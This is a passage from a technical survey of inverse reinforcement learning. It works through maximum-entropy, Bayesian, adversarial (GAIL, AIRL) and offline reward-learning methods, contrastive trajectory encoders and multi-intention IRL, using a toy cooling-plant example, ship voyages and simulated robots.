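The weight on hot hours has the right sign, but the weight on cooling is positive when it should be negative, since each hour of cooling reduces this operator's reward by 1. The second step makes this error worse.

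The reason is the cooling in the third hour. Cooling in the first or second hour prevents a hot hour later in the shift, so a dislike of heat can explain it. Cooling in the third hour prevents a hot fourth hour, but that hour is outside the window, so within the window the cooling has a penalty and no benefit. Only a direct reward for cooling can account for it. With the true weights, the model gives a 27% probability of cooling in the third hour, but the operator cooled then in all four shifts.

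In this example, the model's probability of cooling depends on θ_cool − θ_hot in the first two hours and on θ_cool alone in the third. To match the log, the first two probabilities must equal 7/8, which requires θ_cool − θ_hot = log 7, or about 1.95. The third must equal 1, which requires an infinite θ_cool. The steps therefore keep increasing both weights, and once θ_cool passes 1.95, θ_hot turns positive and the model assigns a positive reward to heat as well.

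The 2010 paper's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that every action has a nonzero probability. When that assumption fails, Ziebart and colleagues suggest matching the features only within a tolerance, which amounts to penalising large weights. Subtracting 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights from *L* gives finite weights of about −0.17 for a hot hour and +1.70 for cooling, but they are still badly wrong.

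A better remedy is to count the temperature at the end of the third hour as well. Each of the three coolings then prevents a hot hour that the model counts, and the best fit has θ_cool − θ_hot = log 11, or about 2.4. But the logged decisions don't determine the individual weights, because hot hours and cooling hours now always add up to three. Starting from zero, the algorithm gives θ_hot = −1.2 and θ_cool = +1.2. An engineer who knows from the electricity bill that cooling costs 1 can fix θ_cool at −1 and obtain −3.4 for θ_hot. This penalty is larger than the true value of 2 because the operator chose the better action more consistently than the model predicts with the true weights. For processes that never stop, an analyst could avoid the distortion from the last hour by matching long-run averages per step, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average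 Reward* (2026) does for large populations of interacting decision-makers.

### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy methods return a single set of weights, however weak the evidence for it. Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward function a probability. It starts from a prior, *P*(*r*), which expresses what the analyst believed beforehand, and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions:

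*P*(*r* | log) ∝ *P*(*r*) × Π *P*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *r*)

A common choice for the last term makes each action's probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* assumes that the operator acts optimally afterwards. Suppose the analyst knows that cooling costs 1 and thinks a hot hour equally likely to cost 1, 2 or 3. The plant runs for ever, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the log contains the same eleven coolings and one wait. The last column shows what a controller should do if engineers then fit the vent:

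| Cost of a hot hour | Predicted share of cooling | Probability after seeing the log | Better action with the vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.5% | Wait, by 0.55 |
| 2 | 69% | 18% | Wait, by 0.10 |
| 3 | 85% | 82% | Cool, by 0.35 |

A program that reported only the best-fitting candidate would give a penalty of 3 for a hot hour, and the controller would keep cooling. The posterior also gives a chance of almost one in five that the operator would rather wait. Averaged over the three candidates, cooling is still better by about 0.27, so the controller should cool. If the stakes were higher, the same posterior might justify asking the operator first. The posterior depends on what the analyst puts into it, however. If the true penalty is 5 but the analyst never listed 5 as a candidate, the posterior cannot identify it.

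The main drawback of Bayesian IRL is computation, since each candidate reward requires solving a separate planning problem. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated the method only in fairly simple environments, such as small problems with discrete states.

Ziebart and colleagues also criticised the usual action model in their 2008 paper. If three equally good routes connect two towns, and two of them share their first road before forking, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability equally between the two first roads, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. An operator's apparent preferences then depend partly on where the options branch. In the taxi test, the action model's predicted routes shared 77.3% of their distance with the real ones, 1.5 percentage points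 less than the maximum-entropy model's.

### Neural rewards and adversarial training

A weighted sum needs a feature supplied by the analyst to express that heat matters only when pressure is also high, whereas a neural network can learn the combination itself. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient keeps its form with a neural reward *r*_θ. The program still subtracts the model's average of Σ γ^*t* ∇*r*_θ(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) from the operator's. The feature-matching argument no longer applies, but the method still maximises the likelihood of the log.

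A more flexible reward model is not always better. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. A neural reward predicted each move by unfamiliar vessels about 30% better than a linear one, as measured by likelihood. But complete routes generated from the neural reward were 12 to 14 times the correct length, while those from the linear reward were the most realistic in the comparison.

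The model's average is the part of the gradient that takes the most computation, because calculating it exactly means solving the whole decision problem after every change to the reward. Adversarial methods approximate it by training two networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The policy acts in a simulator. The discriminator receives a mixture of the operator's decisions and the policy's, and estimates the probability that each came from the operator. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to make decisions that the discriminator attributes to the operator. The discriminator trains on the new mixture, and the cycle repeats.

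Ho and Ermon introduced this set-up in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Its objective is

min over π, max over *D*: E_operator[ log *D*(*s*, *a*) ] + E_π[ log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)) ]

For any given policy, the discriminator's best output for action *a* in state *s* is *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the share of the operator's decisions that take that action in that state, and *q* is the policy's share. Cooling in a normal hour accounts for ten of the operator's twelve decisions in the four shifts, or 83%, but only 33% of a random policy's decisions. The best output is therefore 0.71 for cooling in a normal hour and 0.20 for waiting in one, so the policy learns to cool more.

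When the policy matches the operator, *p* equals *q* everywhere, so the discriminator always outputs ½ and contains no information that could serve as a reward. Kang therefore classes GAIL as a method for imitation, not for recovering rewards. In the Arctic study, GAIL also predicted the next move less well than behavioural cloning, with an average log-probability of −1.38. A cloned sequence model that used earlier moves in the voyage reached −0.82.

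Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, changes the discriminator so that a reward survives training:

*D*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = exp *f*(*s*, *s′*) / ( exp *f*(*s*, *s′*) + π(*a* | *s*) ), with *f*(*s*, *s′*) = *g*(*s*) + γ *h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*)

The formula now includes the policy's probability, so an output of ½ means that *f* equals log π(*a* | *s*), and *f* therefore retains information about the operator's choices. The function *g* is meant to be the reward, and *h* is a shaping term, which can change the reward values without changing which policy is best. If the split works, *h* captures whatever depends on how the machine behaved at the time, and an engineer can reuse *g* on a machine that behaves differently.

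Kang shows that if *g* can depend on the action as well as the state, infinitely many splits fit equally well, and training does not favour the true one. Toussaint's slides define *g* this way, so their statement that training automatically gives it "reward semantics" is too optimistic. AIRL recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are not random, the actions connect the states closely enough, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Kang adds that this kind of training is often unstable, so even the last condition is hard to meet.

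In the example plant, AIRL can recover the wrong reward even if only one condition fails. Suppose the operator follows the soft policy for the true costs with a discount factor of 0.9, which means cooling 69% of the time in both states. The first condition fails because the true reward includes a cost for an action, cooling, but the other conditions can still hold. AIRL must fit the behaviour with a reward that depends only on the state. Setting *f* equal to log π and solving gives a cost of 0.89 for a hot hour and no cost for cooling. This reward reproduces the operator's behaviour exactly. However, once engineers fit the vent, a controller using this reward would keep cooling because cooling has no cost, while the operator's true costs favour waiting.

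### Learning from a fixed log

GAIL and AIRL also need an environment where the policy can act during training. Without a simulator, that would have to be the real process, and few managers would let a half-trained policy run it. Offline methods learn the reward from the logged records alone.

The most direct offline method estimates the dynamics from the log and uses the estimate to plan. Zeng and colleagues did this in 2023 and added a penalty that discourages the planned policy from relying on situations with few records. Kang considers the penalty useful but notes that errors in the estimated dynamics carry over into the reward, and that the dynamics are hard to estimate when there are many sensors.

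Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), from 2021, removed the need to train a separate policy against each new reward. It learns the action values *Q* first and calculates the reward from them by rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ E[ *V*(*s′*) ], with *V*(*s*) = log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Every *Q* has a matching reward, so the program can search for a *Q* whose soft policy agrees with the log. Kang's derivation shows that, apart from a penalty on large rewards, the objective is equivalent to maximising the probability of the recorded actions, as in behavioural cloning. Adding any function of the state to *Q* changes the reward but not that probability, so the data can't distinguish between the resulting rewards. The penalty selects among them, but it contains no information about what the operator wanted.

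Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, published in September, trained each part of the model in sequence so that the reward and the policy never had to take turns. Their method starts with a diffusion policy, a form of behavioural cloning that learns to turn random noise into the actions an operator would take. In doing so, the policy learns which small change to an action would make it more typical of the operator. If the operator follows a soft policy, and the method measures actions against a uniform baseline, that direction is also the one in which *Q* rises fastest. The reward then follows in three stages:

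1. Fit a network for *Q* whose slope with respect to the action matches the diffusion policy's, and which scores recorded actions above slightly altered ones. Then estimate *V* from *Q*.
2. Estimate the part of *Q* that depends only on the state, which the slopes cannot reveal. The program prefers values that keep the implied rewards small, and it sets *Q* to zero in states where the task has ended.
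3. Calculate the reward from *Q* and *V*, and train a network to reproduce it.

Chen and colleagues used six simulated tasks: navigating three mazes, controlling a robot arm in a kitchen, turning a pen with a robotic hand, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. The simulators had known rewards, so they could check the learned rewards directly. The table gives average correlations over the six tasks and the training time for the kitchen task. DRAIL, an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator, was the fastest of the older methods on that task.

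| Method | Correlation with true reward | Correlation of rankings | Hours for kitchen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free IRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.87 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 13.72 |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 6.83 |

The loop-free method had the highest correlation on five of the six tasks by each measure. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, it took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest alternative on each task. Removing the second stage made every result worse, so the state-dependent part of *Q* matters in practice even though the operator's choices do not determine it.

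Several features of the method limit its use on operators' logs. It needs actions that vary continuously, such as a valve setting, because a choice between waiting and cooling has no slope. Its second stage squares a quantity calculated from one recorded next state. Kang shows that such squares include a term that depends on how much the next state's value varies. More data does not remove this term, so the stage would probably be less reliable where the dynamics are random. The program never interacts with the process during training, but Chen and colleagues supply it with a second set of trajectories from a simple reference policy, such as one that picks actions at random. A simulator can produce these easily, but a working plant is unlikely to have them on file.

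The method also needs many demonstrations. Its results declined when Chen and colleagues cut the number to half and then to a quarter, because the first stage learns about *Q* only near recorded actions.

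## Encoding whole trajectories with contrastive learning

Most of the methods for recovering a reward function assume that every demonstration reflects the same preferences, so an analyst with a year of voyages by forty ship's masters may first want to know which voyages are similar. Raw records are hard to compare because voyages differ in length, sensors use different units, and leaving an hour late changes the readings at every time step, even if the ship otherwise does the same things.

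An encoder is a neural network that maps each trajectory to an encoding, a vector with a fixed number of entries. An analyst can use encodings to measure how far apart any two trajectories are and to look for groups of similar trajectories. Encodings can also replace hand-chosen features, such as the hot hours and cooling hours of the example plant.

### From readings to a vector

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an encoder for simulated robots as the first stage of a reward-learning method called CoMI-IRL. It works in five steps:

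1. Put all sensor readings and actions on a common scale, by replacing each value with the value of the same rank in a normal distribution. A median reading becomes 0, and a reading higher than 97.5% of the others becomes about 2.
2. Pass the states and the actions through two separate small networks, which pick up fast changes and short patterns. Mark each result with its time step and with whether it is a state or an action.
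3. Interleave the results in their original order, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on, and put an extra summary element at the front.
4. Pass the sequence through a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each element using a weighted mixture of all the others. The summary element can thus collect information from every time step.
5. Read off the summary element's final vector, which has 32 entries, and scale it to length 1.

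All encodings are then points on a sphere. The similarity of two encodings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The first step keeps a faulty sensor from dominating the comparison, but it also makes emergencies look less extreme. If the highest temperature in a log is 400 degrees and the next highest is 90, the two end up with nearly the same value.

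To test the encodings, Mone and colleagues grouped them and scored how well the groups matched the true ones, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). For a two-jointed arm reaching for one of six targets, removing the small networks in the second step cut the score from 0.84 to 0.36. Removing them made almost no difference on two other robots, so the networks probably matter most where behaviours overlap.

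### The contrastive loss

An untrained encoder produces vectors with no useful meaning. Contrastive training starts from pairs of items that the analyst has declared to be matches. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a widely used objective for this, called InfoNCE. For each item, called the anchor, the encoder has to pick out its match from among several non-matches, or negatives. The loss is

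ℓ = −log [ exp(*s*₊/ρ) / ( exp(*s*₊/ρ) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/ρ) ) ]

where *s*₊ is the similarity between the anchor and its match, each *s*ⱼ is the similarity between the anchor and a negative, and ρ is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose that the match has a similarity of 0.9, two negatives have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5:

| | Similarity | Similarity ÷ 0.5 | Exponential | Share of total |
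|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 61% |
| Nearer negative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 27% |
| Farther negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 12% |

The loss is −log 0.61, or about 0.50. An encoder that gave all three the same similarity to the anchor would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

Training raises the match's similarity to the anchor and lowers each negative's in proportion to its share. The nearer negative is therefore pushed away 2.2 times as strongly as the farther one. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss would be 0.02, and the nearer negative would be pushed away 55 times as strongly as the farther one. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives that most resemble the anchor.

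Some of those negatives may resemble the anchor because they reach for the same target. Mone and colleagues used all the other trajectories in a training batch as negatives. With 64 trajectories in a batch and six equally common targets, about ten of an anchor's 63 negatives share its target, but the loss still pushes them away from the anchor. Deliberately choosing difficult negatives can make training less stable. *Contrast & Compress* (2025) tried this on short driving trajectories and found that the encoder could focus too much on outliers. Random negatives in large batches worked well and were simpler.

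Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss favours when there are very many negatives. As their number *M* grows, the average loss minus log *M* approaches

−(1/ρ) E[ *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁺) ] + E[ log E[ exp( *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁻)/ρ ) ] ]

where *f*(*x*) is the anchor's encoding, *x*⁺ is a match and *x*⁻ is a random item. The first term is lowest when matched items have identical encodings, a property that Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is lowest when the encodings spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity. With a finite dataset no encoder can achieve both perfectly, so training settles on a compromise. On images and text, encoders trained directly on measures of the two properties did as well as those trained on the contrastive loss, or better.

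Neither property involves rewards. Uniformity favors encodings that spread trajectories out by whatever varies in the log, except for differences that the matched pairs train the encoder to ignore. If voyages differ mainly in weather and cargo, the encodings will probably reflect mainly those.

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that, after ideal training, the exponential of similarity over temperature is proportional to how much more probable an item is as a match for the anchor than as a random draw. In the example, this ratio is five times as high for the match as for the farther negative. They also used the loss to estimate mutual information, which is how much two variables reveal about each other. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) showed that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information.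 Their corrected version gave accurate estimates but no better encodings, and they concluded that the benefit comes from learning the probability ratios. "Similar" therefore means "likely to be a pair under the analyst's rule", and the analyst can choose among several rules.

### Choosing the matched pairs

The mildest way to form a matching pair is to use the same trajectory twice. Mone and colleagues pass each trajectory through the encoder twice, randomly switching off a tenth of the network's units each time, and treat the two slightly different encodings as a match. This leaves the behaviour intact, but it doesn't directly train the encoder to give two different trajectories similar encodings.

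Other methods alter the trajectory. *CroTad* (2025), which looks for unusual journeys, deletes random points or cuts off the beginning or end, and the encoder learns to ignore whatever is removed. Deleting points is reasonable if the log has gaps, but cutting off the end of a plant operator's shift would teach the encoder to ignore the state in which the operator left the plant, which the operator may have cared about. *MovSemCL* (2025) uses the curvature of a path to guide its alterations, so that training concentrates on sharp turns and rare manoeuvres. That could help to distinguish masters who avoid ice in different ways, but a preference for saving fuel may show mainly in the speed a master keeps on long straight stretches.

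Segments from different parts of one trajectory can also form matches. The encoder then has to find something that stays the same throughout, such as the target that a robot is reaching for. Mone and colleagues matched segments with each other and with the whole trajectory, and compared the results with those from the two noisy encodings alone:

| Matched pairs | Two-jointed arm | Pushing arm | Walking robot |
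|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy encodings | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Noisy encodings and segments | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Using segments improved the groups on all three robots, but each robot had only one goal per trajectory in these tests. An operator who starts a shift by catching up on production and ends it by saving energy would break the rule's assumption of one goal per trajectory, and the encoder would learn to ignore the change.

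Van den Oord and colleagues chose matches by nearness in time, training an encoder to summarise a stretch of recorded speech and pick out what came next. With matches up to 20 milliseconds ahead, a simple classifier could identify the speech sound from the encoding 28.5% of the time, hardly better than with an untrained encoder (27.6%). With matches up to 120 milliseconds ahead, it was right 64.6% of the time. Sounds very close in time share so much fine detail that the encoder can match them without learning anything more general. In a plant where temperatures drift slowly, readings taken a minute apart would probably have the same problem.

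A simple classifier using the speech encodings also identified the speaker among 251 people with 97.4% accuracy, although the encoder was trained without speaker labels. Encodings of operators' trajectories could likewise reveal who the operator was, through a personal habit or the machine that each person usually runs.

The choice of negatives affects how much identity helps the encoder find the match during training. Accuracy on speech sounds was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker, presumably because the encoder could no longer identify the match by voice. An analyst studying how one operator's behaviour varies could likewise draw negatives from that operator's other shifts.

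Matching trajectories by the same operator instead trains the encoder to recognize who the operator is. This makes sense if each operator has stable preferences, which the analyst would need to test first. But it also pushes the encodings of a master's hurried and economical voyages closer together, and separates those of two masters who want the same thing.

### Asking people which trajectories are alike

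People can also decide what counts as similar. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL* (short for similarity-based implicit representation learning), showed people three robot trajectories and asked which two were most alike. If someone picks A and B and leaves out C, the loss is

max( *d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + α, 0 ) + max( *d*(A, B) − *d*(B, C) + α, 0 )

where *d* is the squared distance between two encodings. Each term drops to zero once C is farther away than the matched trajectory by at least the margin α. Similarity answers are meant to show which features matter to people in general. A separate set of preference questions then shows how each person weighs those features.

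Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated users and a robot arm on a tabletop. Each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated users cared about only four features, such as how upright the gripper was and how near it came to a laptop. With 1,000 similarity answers, the encodings predicted these features and the users' preferences better than any alternative. With 100 answers and no other pre-training, they did no better than chance at predicting preferences. An encoder with random weights often beat encoders trained on preference questions, which had probably learned features that coincidentally correlated with the preferred trajectories.

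Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions in a version with only two features. An encoder trained on all their similarity answers captured the features about twice as well as a random one. Training on similarity answers also improved preference predictions, even for a person whose own similarity answers were not used. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the viewing angle, and some struggled when one feature matched and the other did not. In the latter case, the answer depends on how much each feature matters to the person, so the similarity questions may not be entirely separate from preferences. Bobu and colleagues also told participants which two features to consider, so the study is weak evidence that the method can discover concerns an analyst has not thought of.

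Answering such questions is extra work for users. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, looked for similar information in what users were already doing. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small robot that finds lost objects, using a library of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. The interface showed up to 100 options at a time, and people tried some on the robot and ignored the rest. The researchers formed triplets from two options a person had tried and one they had ignored, or the reverse, and used the same kind of loss as SIRL. Participants tried an average of 73 options each, at about nine seconds per option. The interface also let them choose a favourite from a set of three, which took 27 seconds.

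Another 42 people each ranked ten sets of five behaviours. For each person, Dennler and colleagues trained a reward network on 70% of the ranking data and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often the network predicted the person's choices. The encoder in the first row also learned to reconstruct the behaviours.

| Input to the reward network | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
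| Encodings trained on exploratory actions and reconstruction | 97.3% | 94.0% | 97.1% |
| Raw behaviours, with no separately trained encoder | 93.8% | 90.2% | 56.9% |

These figures may be somewhat inflated, because every fifth ranking reused the winners of earlier ones. The large gain on head movements probably came from having fewer parameters to fit to each person's small dataset rather than from training on exploratory actions, since a fixed encoder with random weights did about as well. On videos and sounds, the encoder trained on exploratory actions and reconstruction did better than a random one.

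Most operators' logs contain neither kind of evidence. The closest equivalent to an exploratory action might be a route that a ship's master previewed in planning software and then rejected. A company that wanted to use this method would have to start recording such previews.

### Encodings trained by reconstruction

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression*, avoided matched pairs altogether. Their method, variational trajectory encoding, first divides a trajectory into stretches that each use one skill. A small transformer then compresses the sequence of skills into a probability distribution over a short vector, *e*. A second network, the decoder, receives *e* and each recorded state and has to predict the operator's action. Training maximises

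E[ Σ log *p*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *e*) ] − KL( *q*(*e* | τ) ‖ *N*(0, *I*) )

The first term is behavioural cloning with *e* as an extra input. The second is a penalty that keeps *q*, the distribution over *e*, close to a standard normal, which limits how much detail *e* can hold. The decoder doesn't have to predict the next state, because that depends on the process and not on the operator's policy. *e* only has to hold information that helps predict the actions and isn't already clear from the current state.

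Ge and colleagues trained simulated robots to hop, walk and run, and saved each robot's policy at three stages of training. The hopping robot's average reward, for example, was 409 at the first stage, 885 at the second and 3,207 at the third. The encodings formed three clear groups for each robot, and a classifier identified the stage every time, as did one using a simpler version of the method without the division into skills. The skills mattered more when Ge and colleagues trained policies to imitate trajectories from their encodings. The full method's policies missed the original rewards by an average of 1% to 13%, depending on the robot, compared with 19% to 45% for the simpler version.

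The perfect classification should concern an analyst of preferences, because each robot pursued the same reward at every stage and only its skill changed. Applied to a plant's log, the method might put a trainee and a veteran in different groups even if they wanted the same thing.

Reconstruction can also use the vector's limited capacity for details that people don't care about. In the SIRL simulations, an encoder trained to reconstruct the robot arm's 2,037 numbers did much worse than the other methods. Dennler and colleagues found that adding reconstruction to their contrastive loss often helped with videos and sounds but could hurt with head movements. Gestures of fear and excitement use nearly the same joint positions, so reconstruction places them close together, although people interpret them very differently.

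### Similar behaviour and similar preferences

Grouping trajectories to learn preferences assumes that people act alike if and only if they want the same things. The two-jointed arm tests whether acting differently means wanting different things. It had six targets, but the encodings formed twelve groups because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The encoder scored 0.84, which is exactly the score it would get if every true group split cleanly into two equal halves, so it hardly mixed up the targets.

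The true reward depended on how close the fingertip was to the target and ignored the elbow. Mone and colleagues regard the extra groups as an advantage because they reveal different strategies and let a user choose between them, which is reasonable if someone cares about the elbow's position. But if two crane operators differ only because they learned from different instructors, separating them halves the evidence about their shared aim, and a reward fitted to each group may include a habit as if it were a preference. Human similarity judgements can help with this. In a simplified SIRL simulation, the encoder placed trajectories close together if they stayed equally far from a laptop and held a cup at a similar angle, even when their paths looked quite different.

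The opposite problem, in which people with different aims act alike, is harder to fix. On a calm day, a ship's master who cares about fuel and one who cares about punctuality may hold the same course and speed. In the example plant without the vent, an operator who gives a hot hour a penalty of 2 and one who gives it a penalty of 3 also produce identical shifts. Every encoder therefore gives those shifts identical encodings, whatever its training objective.

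Matching shifts by operator wouldn't help. If a batch contains a match from one operator and an identical shift from the other as a negative, the encoder has to give both the same share of the total. The match then gets at most half, so the loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The encoder could do better only by using an incidental difference between the records, such as a thermometer that reads slightly high in one operator's unit.

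Operators who act less consistently leave more evidence of their preferences. Under the action model from the Bayesian example, the two operators would cool 69% and 85% of the time, so the first would cool for all three hours in 33% of three-hour shifts and the second in 61%. An analyst could infer little about who was on duty from one such shift, but could clearly distinguish the two operators from the mix of encodings over a hundred shifts. If both are perfectly consistent, the analyst needs records from conditions in which their aims lead to different actions, such as a period with the vent. Recognising those conditions requires some idea of the possible reward functions, which an encoder trained on similarity does not provide.

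## Combining trajectory encodings with reward learning

If a log mixes several aims, a single reward fitted to all of it may not describe any of the operators. Suppose two operators of the example plant each work half the hours, and both give an hour of cooling a penalty of 1. The cautious one gives a hot hour a penalty of 3, and the thrifty one gives it no penalty. Under the action model from the Bayesian example, the cautious operator cools 85% of the time and the thrifty one 27%. Together they cool in 56% of the logged hours, and the single hot-hour penalty that best fits this share is 1.37. A controller using that penalty would always cool, which the thrifty operator would think wasteful. Once engineers fitted the vent, the controller would always wait, which the cautious operator would think reckless.

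Multi-intention IRL tries to infer several rewards from such a log without being told which trajectory reflects which aim.

### Sorting trajectories by the reward that explains them

Babes and colleagues proposed an early method in 2011. The dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes it and its successors. The 2011 method starts with a guess at each reward and alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each trajectory came from each reward. The second refits every reward, weighting the trajectories by those probabilities. For example, an eight-hour shift with six coolings and two waits is 43 times as likely under the cautious operator's reward as under the thrifty one's. If the two rewards are equally common, the first step computes a 98% probability that the shift came from the cautious reward.

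The analyst has to choose the number of rewards in advance. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012 with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new group. But most of these methods need a small set of discrete states, and they become slow when readings vary continuously. Mone and colleagues estimated that one such method would take about 50 hours per pass through 30,000 recorded steps from a simulated robot. A faster version that skipped the planning found groups unrelated to the true ones on four of five robots.

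Sorting whole trajectories also assumes that an operator keeps one aim throughout. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) drops this assumption by weighting the possible aims separately at each step. Each aim's weight is proportional to its probability in the observed circumstances, as estimated by a trained network, multiplied by the probability of the recorded action under that aim's reward.

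### Learning a latent context together with the reward

Neural methods usually train one network for all the operators and give it a latent context as an extra input. The latent context is a learned variable meant to capture what distinguishes one operator or mode from another. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) added a latent context to GAIL, the adversarial method that trains a policy to fool a discriminator. In the paper's simplest test, the demonstrations traced three different circles. Ordinary GAIL learned to move in circles but could not distinguish the three.

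In InfoGAIL, the program draws a code *c* from a short list before each run, and the policy receives it at every step. Supplying the code is not enough, because a policy that ignored it could still fool the discriminator. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network, *Q*, to work out the code from the policy's behaviour, and added a term that favours policies whose code is easy to work out:

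*L* = E[ log *Q*(*c* | τ) ] + *H*(*c*)

*H*(*c*) is the entropy of the code. *L* cannot exceed the mutual information between the code and the trajectory. With two equally likely codes, *H*(*c*) is log 2, or 0.69. If the policy ignores the code, *Q* cannot predict it better than chance, and *L* is at most 0. If the code can be identified from every trajectory, *L* reaches 0.69.

Processing whole trajectories of camera images would have taken too much computation, so in practice *Q* received one state and action at a time. This can discard a lot of information. At the example plant, a single decision provides only 0.18 of the possible 0.69 nats of information about which of the two operators made it, whereas a full shift is usually enough to identify the operator.

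InfoGAIL separated the three circles and learned different driving styles from people who drove in a racing simulator. But the analyst must supply the number of codes and how common each one is. Like GAIL, the method produces policies but no reusable reward.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, applied the same idea to AIRL, which does produce a reward. Their method, PEMIRL, has an inference network that estimates the context *m* from a demonstration, a reward *f*(*s*, *a*, *m*) and a policy π(*a* | *s*, *m*). Each round of training has five steps:

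1. Draw demonstrations from the log and estimate the context of each.
2. Run the policy in a simulator with those contexts.
3. Adjust the inference network and the reward so that the contexts are easier to recover from the policy's runs.
4. Adjust the reward, as in AIRL, so that it better distinguishes the demonstrations from the policy's runs.
5. Train the policy on the new reward.

The contexts come from the demonstrations, so nobody has to specify how many operators there are or how often each one worked. After training, the program can estimate *m* from a single demonstration by a new operator, and *f* with that *m* is the operator's inferred reward. Yu and colleagues showed this on simulated mazes and robots, and Vaidheeswaran and colleagues later tried PEMIRL on their Arctic voyages. However, a single demonstration may contain very little information about the operator's preferences,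 as the three-hour shifts of constant cooling did.

Like contrastive encodings, the context can also capture differences unrelated to preferences, and Li and colleagues list levels of expertise among the possibilities.

### Operating modes in a simulated reactor and bioreactor

PEMIRL assumes that the process responds to actions the same way in every context. Plants with several operating modes often break this assumption, because a new recipe or feedstock changes how the equipment behaves. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a version of PEMIRL on two simulated chemical processes, each with two modes. For each experiment, they shuffled together 2,112 demonstrations from both modes to imitate a plant's archive.

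The first process was a bioreactor in which a controller sets the light, *u*₁, and an inflow rate, *u*₂. With *y*₁ as the concentration of reactant, the concentration of product, *y*₂, changes at the rate

d*y*₂/d*t* = *u*₁*y*₁ − *k* *u*₂*y*₁

where *k* is 0.5 in one mode and 0.7 in the other. The demonstrator was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the final concentration of product minus a small penalty for abrupt changes to the controls. The trained controller produced batches much like the demonstrator's in both modes, with slightly lower reward.

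The demonstrator had the same goal in both modes, and only the chemistry differed. The latent context therefore described the machine, although the method's equations treat the dynamics as independent of that context. Any difference between the rewards learned for the two modes would misrepresent the demonstrator's preferences, even if the controller performed well.

The second process was a stirred tank reactor that starts at 88 °C. The controller has to raise the temperature to 90 °C in one mode and lower it to 86 °C in the other, so here the aims do differ. The demonstrations came first from a trained policy and then from a PI controller, a standard feedback rule that responds to the current and accumulated error. The learned controller reached both set points, though it settled slightly off target after training on the trained policy's demonstrations.

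This test provides little evidence about whether the latent context was needed. Lin and colleagues treat the set point as hidden, but it can be recovered by adding two of the controller's inputs, the temperature and its distance from the set point. They present the results as plots of typical runs, without average errors or a comparison with a method that lacks the context. The test involved no human operators.

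### Grouping trajectories first

All these methods learn groups and rewards at the same time, so a failure in one can harm the other. For example, if InfoGAIL's policy never learns to reproduce one operator's behaviour, the network that predicts the code gets no examples of it. CoMI-IRL, the method of Mone and colleagues, first encodes the trajectories with the contrastive encoder described earlier and groups them by their encodings. It then fits a reward to each group with ordinary GAIL or AIRL.

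The program does not need the number of groups in advance. It builds a graph in which each trajectory is a point with links to its *k* nearest neighbours, and similar encodings get stronger links. If the graph falls into separate pieces, as it did for the two simulated arms, those pieces are the groups. If it stays connected, the Leiden algorithm looks for the division with the highest modularity:

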